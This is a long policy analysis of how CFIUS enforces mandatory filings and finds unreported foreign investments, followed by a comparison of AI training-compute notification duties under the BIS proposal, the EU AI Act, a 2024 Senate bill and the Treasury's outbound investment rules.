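CFIUS acts on missed filings. In 2025 it made two formal findings that parties had broken the mandatory filing rule. It also continued to receive reports from parties who thought they might have missed a filing, and it was still investigating some of those cases. Its enforcement page describes an earlier case in which a party failed to submit a mandatory declaration on time. Because this was a first offence that had not harmed national security and had little potential to, CFIUS sent the party a letter recording the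 violation instead of fining it. CFIUS can count such a letter against a party that commits another violation.

This kind of leniency is useful because a company that discovers an old mistake is more likely to report it if it expects a letter rather than a $5 million penalty. But a company deciding whether to file in the first place can read the same enforcement page, and may conclude that it risks little by not filing.

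CFIUS's other sanctions include making a party file all its covered transactions for up to five years, even when filing would otherwise be voluntary, and asking a court for an injunction. CFIUS can also review the unfiled deal itself, and Pillsbury notes that it can do so at any time. That review can end in an order to sell, as it did in July 2025, when the President ordered Suirui Group to give up its interest in Jupiter Systems.

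Law firms advise clients not to rely on the lack of fines. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) tell them to assess the CFIUS risk before closing and to preserve the record behind any decision not to file. Such a record would help show that a company made an honest mistake.

The Treasury has been stricter under a separate program for American investment abroad, which requires notification of some investments in Chinese semiconductor, quantum computing and AI companies and prohibits others. *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026) describes a case from April 2025 in which a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi, an American company, invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, which develops AI for robots. Amidi did not notify the Treasury and was fined more than twice the amount invested. Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty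 for Violation of the Outbound Investment* dates the fine to July 2026, about 18 months after the program took effect. The CFIUS filing duty has been in force since November 2018. The Treasury may be stricter about outbound deals because investors can go ahead with those that only require notification, which makes a fine the obvious sanction for failing to notify. CFIUS can respond to a missed filing by reviewing the deal.

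### The filer's choice

Lawyers sometimes discuss filing as a matter of costs and benefits, as Cooley's *As CFIUS Announces Significant Penalties, Companies and Investors Confront a Shift* (2024) does in its title. Many companies will file simply because the law requires it. For an investor who thinks only about money, filing makes sense if

C < p × (F + q × L)

Filing costs the investor C, including legal fees and delay. If nobody files, CFIUS finds the deal with probability p. The investor then expects a fine of F, and CFIUS also forces a sale with probability q, which causes a loss of L.

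Suppose, using invented numbers, that a foreign fund must file before it pays $1 million for a small stake in a chip start-up and an observer's seat on its board. Filing would cost $150,000. If it does not file, the fund estimates a 5% chance that CFIUS will find the deal. If CFIUS finds it, the fund estimates a 20% chance of a forced sale, which would lose it $500,000. The risk of a forced sale therefore adds 20% × $500,000, or $100,000, to the expected cost of being found.

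| Fine the fund expects if CFIUS finds the deal | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper to file? |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million, the current maximum | 5% × $5.1 million = $255,000 | Yes |
| $1 million, the maximum before December 2024 | 5% × $1.1 million = $55,000 | No |
| Nothing, only a letter | 5% × $100,000 = $5,000 | No |

The higher maximum is enough to change the fund's decision only if the fund believes CFIUS would impose it. If the fund expects a letter, filing costs $150,000 and silence costs $100,000, even if CFIUS is certain to find the deal.

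For a large acquisition, by contrast, silence can cost more than filing. Suppose a company pays $400 million for a sensor maker and announces the deal publicly, which gives CFIUS a 60% chance of noticing it. Filing would cost $1 million. If CFIUS notices the deal, the chance of a forced sale is only 5%, but that sale would lose the buyer $120 million. The expected cost of silence is therefore 60% × 5% × $120 million, or $3.6 million, without any fine. The buyer would file for safe harbor, as large buyers did before 2018.

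Safe harbor can also matter to the small fund for a reason missing from the inequality. Someone may later want to buy the fund's stake, lend to the start-up or acquire the start-up. That person's lawyers can ask whether CFIUS has cleared the fund's investment, even if the Treasury has never noticed it. One commenter on the 2024 rule noted that parties sometimes make clearance a condition of closing.

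Let S stand for what clearance is worth in those later dealings. The test becomes

C < p × (F + q × L) + S

Suppose the fund sees a one-in-five chance that a future buyer will insist on clearance, and that not having it would then cost the fund $1 million through a lower price or a lost sale. S is then $200,000, more than the cost of filing. Because S is not multiplied by p, it remains even when detection is unlikely and CFIUS imposes no fines. The fund gets this benefit only if CFIUS clears the deal, which an "unable to conclude" answer does not do.

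The risk that safe harbor removes can also grow over time. If CFIUS has a 2% chance of finding the deal in any one year, it has about an 18% chance of finding it within ten years. A start-up that succeeds attracts more attention, and its investors have more to lose from a forced sale.

None of this works well against an investor who expects CFIUS to refuse. Suppose another fund wants the same stake mainly to learn how the chips work. It values the deal at $3 million more than the price and thinks CFIUS would block it four times out of five. Filing would cost this fund $150,000 in fees and delay plus an expected $2.4 million in lost value, or $2.55 million in total. Even if it expects the maximum fine, filing is cheaper only if the chance of detection is at least 50%. The fund also has little hope of safe harbor, so S is close to zero. And if its observer has already seen the designs, a forced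 sale will not remove that knowledge.

The duty to file also binds the start-up, which can file even if the investor won't. A $5 million fine could ruin a young company, and it gains nothing from hiding a foreign investor's plans. But it might not file if it doesn't know about the duty, or if it is short of money and reluctant to upset an investor who is ready to pay.

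## How the Treasury finds deals nobody reported

If neither the investor nor the American company files, CFIUS has to find the deal itself. It uses the term "non-notified transaction" for any unfiled deal it has the power to review, whether or not filing was compulsory.

### What Congress ordered

FIRRMA's requirement that CFIUS look for these deals is in section 721(b)(1)(H) of the Defense Production Act, now in the U.S. Code under *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers*. Congress did not set a target for how many deals CFIUS should find or give it a general right to inspect private companies' shareholder lists.

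Congress also told CFIUS to report every year on its methods, possible improvements and the resources they would take, and how many deals it identified and flagged for further review. CFIUS says little about resources. For 2025, it mentions hiring more staff and evaluating new tools and datasets, but gives no headcount or cost.

### The team

Before 2018, the member agencies searched for unreported deals themselves, with the thin staffing that GAO's auditors described. FIRRMA let the Treasury centralize the work, and Winston & Strawn's *Nowhere to Hide* describes the team the Treasury then began to build. At first the team had no office of its own. Linklaters' *Slowing Down in More Ways than One*, which discusses the figures for 2022, attributes the work to the office that also polices the conditions CFIUS attaches to deals.

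The Treasury now has a separate Office of Non-Notified Detection and Response, one of six offices within its Office of Investment Security. According to CFIUS's *OIS Leadership Structure*, this office contacts the parties to unfiled deals, asks them to file where necessary, and investigates possible breaches of the compulsory filing rule.

Those investigations sometimes reveal confusion about the rule. CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2023 describes several investigations, some of which ended in formal findings that the parties had broken the rule. They also led the Treasury to publish guidance on when it considers a deal complete. Notice is due 30 days before that date, which can be unclear because an investor may receive shares before the board seat that goes with them.

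The Treasury has been hiring people who understand the technology as well as the deals. In 2022 it began recruiting experts in fields such as cybersecurity and the natural sciences, and in 2025 it set up an Office of Research and Analysis. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) describes the new office as an in-house technical branch of scientists, engineers and data specialists. They could help especially with unfiled deals, where no filing explains the product. A case officer may learn from a press release that a foreign fund has invested in a company making optical chips, but it takes an engineer to judge whether export controls cover the chips.

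The office also works on filed deals and on the separate program for American investment abroad, so it can spend only part of its time looking for unreported deals. CFIUS has not published how many people work in either office. Pilkerton wrote that member agencies faced "considerable staffing shortages" in 2025.

### Where the leads come from

The most routine source is the news. *CFIUS* (2021), a DealLawyers.com blog post that quotes Winston & Strawn's memo, describes case officers checking press releases, bankruptcy filings and commercial databases every business day. Checking bankruptcy filings made sense because Brown and Singh had listed assets bought out of bankruptcy among the gaps in CFIUS's coverage.

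This works best for deals that somebody announces. A listed company has to disclose an important sale, and a large private company usually wants the publicity. A start-up raising money privately generally files a short form with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator. The form gives the amount raised and the number of investors, but not their names. A foreign investor who takes a small part of a funding round led by an American fund may not appear in any public record.

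Other agencies refer deals from their own records, which vary in quality. The State Department keeps a register of companies that make military goods on the Munitions List, and those companies must tell the department 60 days before selling control to a foreign buyer. But companies that produce the dual-use technologies on the Commerce Department's list need not register, according to CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2021. Commerce has records of companies that applied for an export licence or asked for help classifying a product, but a start-up that has never exported may have done neither. The Treasury cannot simply compare a list of new foreign investments with a list of critical-technology companies, because neither list is complete.

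Foreign owners of US farmland must report their holdings to the Agriculture Department, but GAO found in January 2024 that the department was not sharing this information with CFIUS agencies promptly. Defense officials wanted to receive it more than once a year. In July 2025 the Treasury and Agriculture signed a memorandum committing them to share more information about relevant purchases.

CFIUS also takes tips from the public, through a mailbox at the Treasury. A competitor who lost a bid, a former employee or a neighbour may know things that aren't in any database. In its *Annual Report to Congress* for 2020, CFIUS suggested that it could find more deals if more people knew about the mailbox, and it repeated the suggestion a year later. Members of Congress also send in cases.

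In 2023, CFIUS added classified reporting and voluntary self-disclosures to its published list of sources. Intelligence agencies presumably passed on information before then, but self-disclosure may have been new, since that year CFIUS received its first report from a party that might have missed a mandatory declaration.

CFIUS does not publish how many leads come from each source, or which sources produce the cases that matter.

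### From a lead to a review

The team identifies thousands of potential cases a year, so its first screening has to be crude. Officials look for deals that might fall within CFIUS's powers and might raise a security concern. They then examine a much smaller group more closely and decide which to open as official inquiries.

The investor's country appears to strongly affect which deals the Treasury asks about. *National Security* (2025), another DealLawyers.com post, summarises the law firm Cooley's experience of these inquiries since the Treasury stepped up its search in 2020. About 56% of the inquiries it handled involved Chinese investors, and 14% involved investors from Singapore. Cooley's clients are not a random sample of the companies the Treasury contacts, but a strong emphasis on China would fit the concerns that led to FIRRMA.

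Until the end of 2024, when officials contacted the parties to an unfiled deal, CFIUS's rules let them ask for whatever information they needed to decide whether the committee had jurisdiction. Under the November 2024 rule, they can also ask whether the parties had to file and request information that would show whether the deal may raise security considerations. Fenwick's *CFIUS Annual Report Shows Oversight and Monitoring Remain Active* lists this broader scope among the year's notable procedural changes. The rule also made it easier for the committee to use subpoenas, including against people who are not parties to the deal, such as a bank that arranged the financing.

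This changed what officials can learn before they ask for a filing. Under the old wording, a company could answer questions about ownership but decline to explain what its technology did. CFIUS could still find out by asking for a filing, but that is a slow and expensive way to learn that a deal is harmless.

If the answers suggest that the deal is covered and may raise security considerations, CFIUS asks the parties to file. Some parties file before CFIUS asks, which lets them prepare their case at their own pace. If the parties refuse to file, any member agency can start a review anyway, so refusing gains them very little and annoys the people who will decide the case.

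After CFIUS receives a filing, it puts the deal through the ordinary review. CFIUS says that deals found this way are among the most complex it considers, and in its reports for 2022 and 2023 it added that they often need conditions.

Morgan Lewis' *CFIUS Annual Report for 2024* (2025) points out that no statute of limitations protects old deals. Mondaq's *The CFIUS Non-Notified Docket* notes that by the time of a late review, the investor and the American business may be so intertwined that separating them costs too much.

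### The yearly figures

CFIUS has changed what it counts twice since 2020, so no column in the table below covers all six years except the requests.

| Year | Put forward to the committee | Investigated | Inquiries opened | Requests to file | Filed before a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 117 | – | – | 17 | – |
| 2021 | 135 | – | – | 8 | – |
| 2022 | 84 | – | – | 11, plus 8 from earlier years' cases | – |
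| 2023 | – | – | 60 | 13 | 3 |
| 2024 | – | 98 | 76 | 12 | 5 |
| 2025 | – | 90 | 62 | 9 | 2 |

Through 2022, CFIUS counted deals that its staff "put forward to the Committee for consideration". From 2023 it counted the official inquiries that the Treasury opened, which are not necessarily the same thing, and in 2024 it added the number of deals investigated beforehand. Linklaters cautions that the 2022 figure leaves out some of the requests for information that companies received, which can be costly to answer.

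The numbers of requests are not quite comparable from year to year either. For 2020 and 2021, CFIUS counted only requests that arose from deals identified in the same year. For 2022, it reported those requests and requests from older cases separately. Since then, it has reported a single number without tying it to that year's inquiries.

White & Case's *CFIUS 2023 Annual Report Shows Decrease in Filings* calculates that requests rose from 6% of cases in 2021 to 13% in 2022 and 22% in 2023, but the 13% leaves out eight requests from older cases, as the firm mentions. With them, CFIUS made 19 requests in 2022, equal to 23% of that year's cases, so the rate did not rise from 2022 to 2023. The figures therefore don't show that officials got steadily better at picking the right deals.

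CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2022 partly explains the fall from 135 cases to 84. The team started with a backlog of deals that predated FIRRMA. These older deals took up about 80% of its work on unfiled deals in 2020, 26% in 2021 and less than 1% in 2022. If the share of work roughly matched the share of cases, the team put forward about 23 newer deals in 2020, 100 in 2021 and 83 in 2022. On that rough estimate, its search for recent deals grew much more in 2021, and shrank less in 2022, than the totals suggest.

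The figures for 2024 and 2025 use the same definitions and can be compared step by step.

| Step | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated deals that became inquiries | 76 of 98 (78%) | 62 of 90 (69%) |
| Inquiries followed by a request to file | 12 of 76 (16%) | 9 of 62 (15%) |
| Inquiries followed by a filing before any request | 5 of 76 (7%) | 2 of 62 (3%) |
| Inquiries followed by either | 17 of 76 (22%) | 11 of 62 (18%) |

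The percentages are approximate because a request made in January may belong to an inquiry opened the previous autumn. The first screening removes far more deals than any later step. CFIUS says only that it identified "thousands" of deals, which must mean at least 2,000, so it investigated no more than 4.5% of them in 2025. Fewer than one in 180 led to a request or an early filing.

One agency alone already had thousands of leads in 2016, before the Treasury had a central team. A large number at this stage mostly shows how many foreign investments there are and how little work it takes to search a database for them.

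The later figures also contradict CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2024, which states that when the committee asks for more information about an unfiled deal, the parties in most instances file a notice. CFIUS opened 76 inquiries that year and requested filings in 12 cases, and the parties filed early in five, so most inquiries cannot have ended in a filing. The same sentence appeared in the 2020 report and probably dates from a time when officials contacted parties only about the few deals that worried them most.

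All the 2025 numbers are lower than those for 2024, and CFIUS does not explain why. The lapses in government funding may account for some of the drop. Investors may also have been filing more on their own, which would fit the rise in declarations.

### Three deals that ended in presidential orders

Presidents have ordered the buyers in at least three unfiled deals to sell since 2024.

| Buyer and purchase | Deal closed | Order | Time between | Deadline to sell |
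|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineOne: land in Cheyenne, Wyoming | June 2022 | 13 May 2024 | About 23 months | 120 days |
| Suirui: Jupiter Systems | February 2020 | 8 July 2025 | Almost five and a half years | 120 days |
| HieFo: chip business of Emcore | 30 April 2024 | 2 January 2026 | About 20 months | 180 days |

MineOne Partners, a British Virgin Islands company with mostly Chinese owners, bought land within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which operates nuclear missiles. It then installed computers to mine cryptocurrency. CFIUS does not require filings for land purchases, so MineOne had not broken a filing rule.

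CFIUS learned of the deal through a tip from the public. The New York Times reported in October 2023 that Microsoft, which ran a data center nearby, had warned the committee in August 2022. If that was the tip, CFIUS learned of the purchase within about two months, and nearly all of the delay came afterwards. President Biden ordered MineOne to sell the land and to remove its equipment within 90 days. He was concerned that specialised foreign equipment so close to the base could aid surveillance.

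This remedy could undo most of the problem. Once the machines are gone and the land has a new owner, the original buyer can no longer watch the base from there, though nobody can take back any information it already collected.

Suirui, a Chinese video-conferencing group, bought Jupiter Systems, a California company whose equipment runs the large video displays in control rooms. The Treasury was concerned that someone might compromise Jupiter's products, which customers used in military and critical infrastructure settings. President Trump did not explain in his order how officials had learned of the purchase. The deal closed in the same month the full FIRRMA regulations took effect, when the team was still spending most of its time on older deals.

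A sale is less effective here because it can prevent a future owner from tampering with new products but does not address the equipment Jupiter sold during more than five years under Suirui's ownership. Customers worried about that equipment have to inspect or replace it themselves.

HieFo, an American company controlled by a Chinese citizen, paid only about $2.9 million for Emcore's business in indium phosphide chips, which are used in optical communications. Emcore was a listed company and had announced the sale, so an official reading press releases could have noticed it. The Treasury identified a risk that the buyer would gain access to Emcore's designs and know-how, and a risk that it might divert chips away from American customers.

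HieFo's purchase is the closest of the three to what worried Congress in 2018. The price would have been too low to attract attention on its own, and the valuable part was knowledge. An order to sell can restore the supply of chips to American customers, but HieFo had already had 20 months to learn how the factory worked.

The three cases involve very different kinds of purchase, and only in MineOne's is it publicly known how CFIUS learned of the deal. They can't be used to infer how fast the process usually is, because a deal ends in an order only when the parties and CFIUS fail to agree on anything milder. CFIUS does not publish how long it took to find other unfiled deals, or how many of them ended in conditions or a quiet sale.

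### The deals nobody finds

Nobody publishes an estimate of how many reportable deals CFIUS misses. Nine requests in a year could therefore mean that nearly everyone with a worrying deal files it, or that the team finds very few of those who don't. The annual report would look the same whether the team found nine of ten deals that deserved a request or nine of 300. In the second case, it would have missed 97% of them.

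The number of requests is also a poor measure of compliance with the filing duty. CFIUS makes requests about deals that may raise security considerations, whether or not the parties had to file. It has not said publicly whether it found a breach of that duty in any of the deals behind its nine requests in 2025.

Self-disclosures are better evidence that breaches exist, but they come from the people most willing to admit a mistake. Investors who hid a deal on purpose are unlikely to disclose it.

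Linklaters points out that Britain and several European countries, whose regimes are newer, review many more deals than CFIUS does. The gap may reflect their different filing rules, since a regime that requires more filings will review more deals even if CFIUS misses none.

CFIUS could estimate the number it misses by comparing sources. Biologists use the same method to count fish: they catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that market monitoring finds 40 deals that deserve a request and other sources find 20, of which ten are on both lists. Monitoring has caught half of the deals that the other sources found. If it catches half of all such deals, there are

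40 × 20 / 10 = 80

in total. The two lists together contain 50 different deals, so CFIUS would be missing about 30.

The method assumes that being on one list does not change a deal's chance of being on the other. That is doubtful here, because case officers and tipsters are both more likely to notice a deal that makes the news. The overlap between the lists would then be too large and the estimate of missed deals too low. The estimate would still be useful as a minimum, and CFIUS already has the records needed to calculate it.

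Auditors could check more directly by asking a random sample of companies that make critical technologies to list their foreign investors, then counting the reportable deals CFIUS had never seen. But without a register of such companies at Commerce, the sample would probably leave out young companies that have never applied for a licence.

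## Duties to notify training runs

Companies that make critical technologies are hard to list, but few companies have enough hardware to train the largest AI models. In January 2024, BIS identified the likely developers and sent them a compulsory survey about their plans.

### The American survey and the unfinished rule

The survey carried out Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required Commerce to collect information from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to do so. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report it.

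In September 2024, BIS proposed in the Federal Register to replace the one-off survey with a standing duty to report. A company would have to notify the agency if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. It would also have to report a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and fast connections between the machines.

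The order's definition depended on what a model could do, which a developer can't know before training it. BIS avoided this problem by basing the first notice only on the number of operations, for any kind of AI model. It specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, with a lower threshold of 10^23 operations.

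Notices would be due on the 15th of January, April, July and October, and each would list the runs and clusters planned for the next six months. The first notice could be a short email. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to answer any request for clarification. If a company that had reported once later had nothing to report, it would have to confirm this each quarter until it had done so seven times in a row.

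BIS's questions had to cover:

- current and planned training, and the physical and digital security around it,
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them,
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and
- other matters of safety, reliability or national security.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the government survey industries that matter to national defence. BIS therefore justified the rule largely by the defence industry's needs, such as knowing whether military suppliers could rely on these models and whether adversaries could steal or misuse them. Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) that the reports would help officials understand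 the capabilities and security of the most advanced systems.

The proposal gave BIS no power to stop a run. It also set no penalty of its own, leaving only the Act's general penalty for wilfully refusing to supply information, a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for any company able to train such a model, though the prison term might do more to deter an executive. BIS would have kept the reports confidential.

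BIS expected the rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies, which would together spend about 5,000 hours a year complying. If there were 15, each would spend roughly 333 hours a year, or two months of one employee's time.

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and BIS did not finalise the rule. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a President could order a similar survey without new legislation as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act.

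### Three days or a month

How useful a notice is depends partly on how long the run lasts. Consider a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume that training uses 40% of their capacity:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

At that rate, the cluster takes 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days, to reach 10^25 operations. It takes ten times as long, about 29 days, to reach 10^26. By the earlier rule of six operations per parameter per token, 10^26 operations are enough to train a trillion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens.

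The cluster's theoretical peak is exactly 10^20 operations a second, so one more chip would take it over BIS's other threshold, which applies to clusters. The two thresholds are reasonably consistent, because the smallest cluster a company had to report could complete the smallest reportable run in about a month.

That relationship changes as clusters grow. Half a million chips, each two and a half times as fast, would reach 10^26 operations in 2.3 days at the same 40% utilization. If developers had to give notice when a run crossed the threshold, officials would then receive it within days of the start of training, but they would also have little time to act before the run ended.

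### The European duty

The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total. The term broadly covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training a model above the threshold at tens of millions of euros. The estimate for the 100,000-chip cluster is similar. Its 2.9 days of training amount to about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments.

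According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition or it becomes known that the model will. The Act's recital 112, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, explains that companies allocate computing power well in advance and so can know before training is complete that a model will cross the threshold. The two weeks could therefore begin when a company commits its chips to a run, and could end before the run starts. But because plans change, a company could argue that nothing was "known" until the count of operations was close to 10^25.

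The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The company can also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the computation used. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model is still presumed to pose systemic risk.

Under CFIUS's trigger, an investor who wrongly concludes that no export licence is needed files nothing. The European procedure avoids this weakness. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has to notify the Commission even if it thinks the model poses no systemic risk, and it makes that argument with the notice, so officials can check it.

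If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that nobody reported, it can designate the model itself. It can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations, using criteria that include the model's size, training data, abilities and number of users. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to models that may qualify. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

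Designation requires a company to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but does not stop it from training or selling the model. The Commission can designate a model without receiving a notice, so a company that fails to notify may postpone these duties but does not escape them.

The notification duty has applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act requires it to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but not the notifications.

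### The Senate bill of 2024

In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill resembled CFIUS more closely than the BIS proposal or the AI Act did, because a notice could lead to a government review and a ban. It expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The bill covered models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and were either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or cybersecurity. Before deploying such a model, a developer would have had to test it with an evaluation designed by a new office in the Commerce Department, then send the office written notice and the results. The office could open a review, which it would have had to finish within 90 days of accepting the notice. If the developer had not done enough to reduce the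 risk of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber harm, the office could prohibit deployment. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

The bill set penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking any of its requirements, and up to ten years in prison for knowingly deploying a prohibited model. A company that released a model and sent its notice 90 days late could have faced up to $90 million in penalties.

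The bill did not require a company to wait until the 90 days ended, though it let the Secretary set timelines by regulation. The rule on compulsory CFIUS filings has a similar gap.

No provision required separate notice of a training run. The U.S. Senate text defined developers to include anyone taking steps to start a run, and would have required them to report on their security and on red-teaming during development. But the bill defined a covered model as one already "accessible to users in the United States". Read literally, that excluded models still in training. That reading is also hard to reconcile with a duty to give notice before release, so a court would probably have read the definition to include models about to become accessible.

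Owners of data centres with a capacity of 10^20 operations a second would have had to report each centre's location and owner. This would have given officials some indirect warning of very large runs, since they would have known where companies could carry them out, but not when the runs were happening.

### When each notice would arrive

Suppose the 100,000-chip cluster begins a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations on 1 May. The run passes 10^25 late on 3 May, passes 10^26 late on 29 May and finishes on 13 June. The company offers the model to the public on 1 September, in Europe and the United States. The table gives the latest date for notice under each scheme, depending on when the company settled its plan.

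| Scheme | Plan settled on 1 March | Plan settled on 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal | 15 April, before the run | 15 July, a month after the run |
| AI Act, if the two weeks start with the plan | 15 March, before the run | 4 May, on the run's fourth day |
| AI Act, if they start when the run passes 10^25 | 17 May, during the run | 17 May, during the run |
| Senate bill | Before release on 1 September | Before release on 1 September |

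BIS's quarterly notification dates were convenient for companies, but they were about three months apart, so this run could have started and finished between them. The company that settled its plan in March and notified BIS on 15 April could still have waited until mid-May to answer the agency's questions, and by then the run would have been about a third complete.

A company building a new cluster of this size would normally plan its use far more than ten days ahead, but one that already operates such a cluster can quickly switch it to a different job or extend a run. If it had planned to stop at 9 × 10^25 operations and decided at that point to continue, it would cross 10^26 in less than three days.

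Early notice gives officials time to ask about security. A later notice won't recover weights stolen halfway through the run. This run is already two-thirds complete when it passes 10^26. Full test results come only after training, though there may still be time to discuss the model's release.

A single notice will therefore always be incomplete. BIS's design dealt with this by following a short early notice with questions and quarterly updates. The AI Act also requires the developer to assess risks and report incidents after the first notice.

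None of the three schemes expressly required a company to pause training. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for 30 days at $2 per chip per hour would cost $144 million, so companies would want any required waiting period to run while they were still preparing the cluster and the data.

### The Treasury's own compute figures

The Treasury, which chairs CFIUS, already uses compute thresholds in the outbound investment program under which it fined Amidi. It published the program's rules in the Federal Register in November 2024, and they took effect on 2 January 2025.

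The rules sort American investments in Chinese AI companies by the purpose of the companies' systems and the computation used to train them. According to Pillsbury's summary of the current rules, prohibited investments include those in companies developing AI exclusively designed or intended for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance uses, and those in companies developing any system trained with more than 10^25 operations. The limit is 10^24 for systems trained mainly on biological sequences. The National Law Review reports that, below these limits, investors must notify the Treasury if the system was trained with more than 10^23 operations. For some purposes, including cybersecurity and the control of robots, they must notify it regardless of the amount of computation.

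The lowest threshold covers fairly small models. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10^23 operations. A company could do this in under three days on 1,000 of the chips in the earlier example, or in 42 minutes on the full cluster.

The investor has to apply a threshold to someone else's training run. A developer can read the amount of compute from its own records, but an American fund has to get it from a Chinese company that may not want to disclose it. Nixon Peabody (2024) describes the resulting burden of investigation and points out that the Treasury does not review and clear transactions, or even issue advisory opinions. An investor who notifies therefore gets nothing like CFIUS's safe harbor.

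The notice is also due after the deal closes, as Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) explains, so its main use is to show officials where American money is going. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, or roughly five a month, for semiconductors and AI together. The department was also watching for investments that nobody had reported. It did not publish how many notifications depended on the compute threshold.

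Congress wrote the program into statute in December 2025 through the COINS Act, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*. On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed implementing rules that would remove the compute thresholds. The rules would prohibit investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, which the proposal calls a "super intelligence system", according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026).

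Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes the change to a recognition that AI is advancing too fast for any single benchmark to identify the advanced models. It notes that the new definition would include agent software, drones and self-driving cars. Comments are due by 7 December 2026 and the final rule by 13 March 2027. *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, confirms that the current thresholds remain in force until then. It adds that the proposal would extend the program beyond China to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia.

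The proposal is evidence that fixed thresholds can go out of date within two years. Under it, the Treasury would stop distinguishing between AI systems, so it does not offer a better way to choose which training runs to report. Treating all AI systems alike is workable for a ban on investing in companies from five countries, but a domestic duty to notify every AI model would give officials more reports than they could handle from people training small models on a few chips.

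### What a count of operations misses

Training computation is easy to measure, but governments worry about what a model can do, and the computation needed for a given ability falls as developers find better methods. Suppose it halves every eight months. An ability that first took 10^26 operations would take about 10^25 just over two years later, and a threshold fixed at 10^26 would then miss runs that reached the same ability with about a tenth of the computation.

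DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good example of how far below a threshold a strong model can fall. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Only the parameters in use count, so the estimate is

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24

That is a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of BIS's. Yet the model performed about as well as some models trained with far more computation.

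After a model's initial training, developers now put much of their effort into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. BIS counted this as training, but its proposal set a threshold for "any AI model training run" without making clear whether successive runs on the same model added up. A developer that used 7 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning might have treated them as two runs, each below the 10^26 threshold. The AI Act's threshold covers all the computation used to train a model, so it would include both.

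A company can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. The small model acquires some of the large model's abilities with a fraction of the computation. Suppose a trillion-parameter model generates 2 trillion tokens of training data. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this uses 4 × 10^24 operations. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on the data takes another 3.6 × 10^23. The AI Act's recitals include the generation of synthetic data in the count, but the total is about 4.4 × 10^24, less than half the threshold. The computation used to train the large model does not count towards the small model's total.

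Users can also get more out of a model after training by having it do more computation before it answers. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens. If it works through a million tokens before answering, it uses a thousand times as many operations and may solve much harder problems. None of this extra computation counts toward a threshold based on training.

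### Screening, updating and spending

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defend compute as an initial filter for deciding which models deserve closer attention, not as a measure of risk. Such a filter suits notification because wrongly including a harmless model imposes little burden. BIS estimated that the whole American scheme would have taken 5,000 hours a year. A ban based on the same compute threshold would need much stronger evidence that models above it were dangerous.

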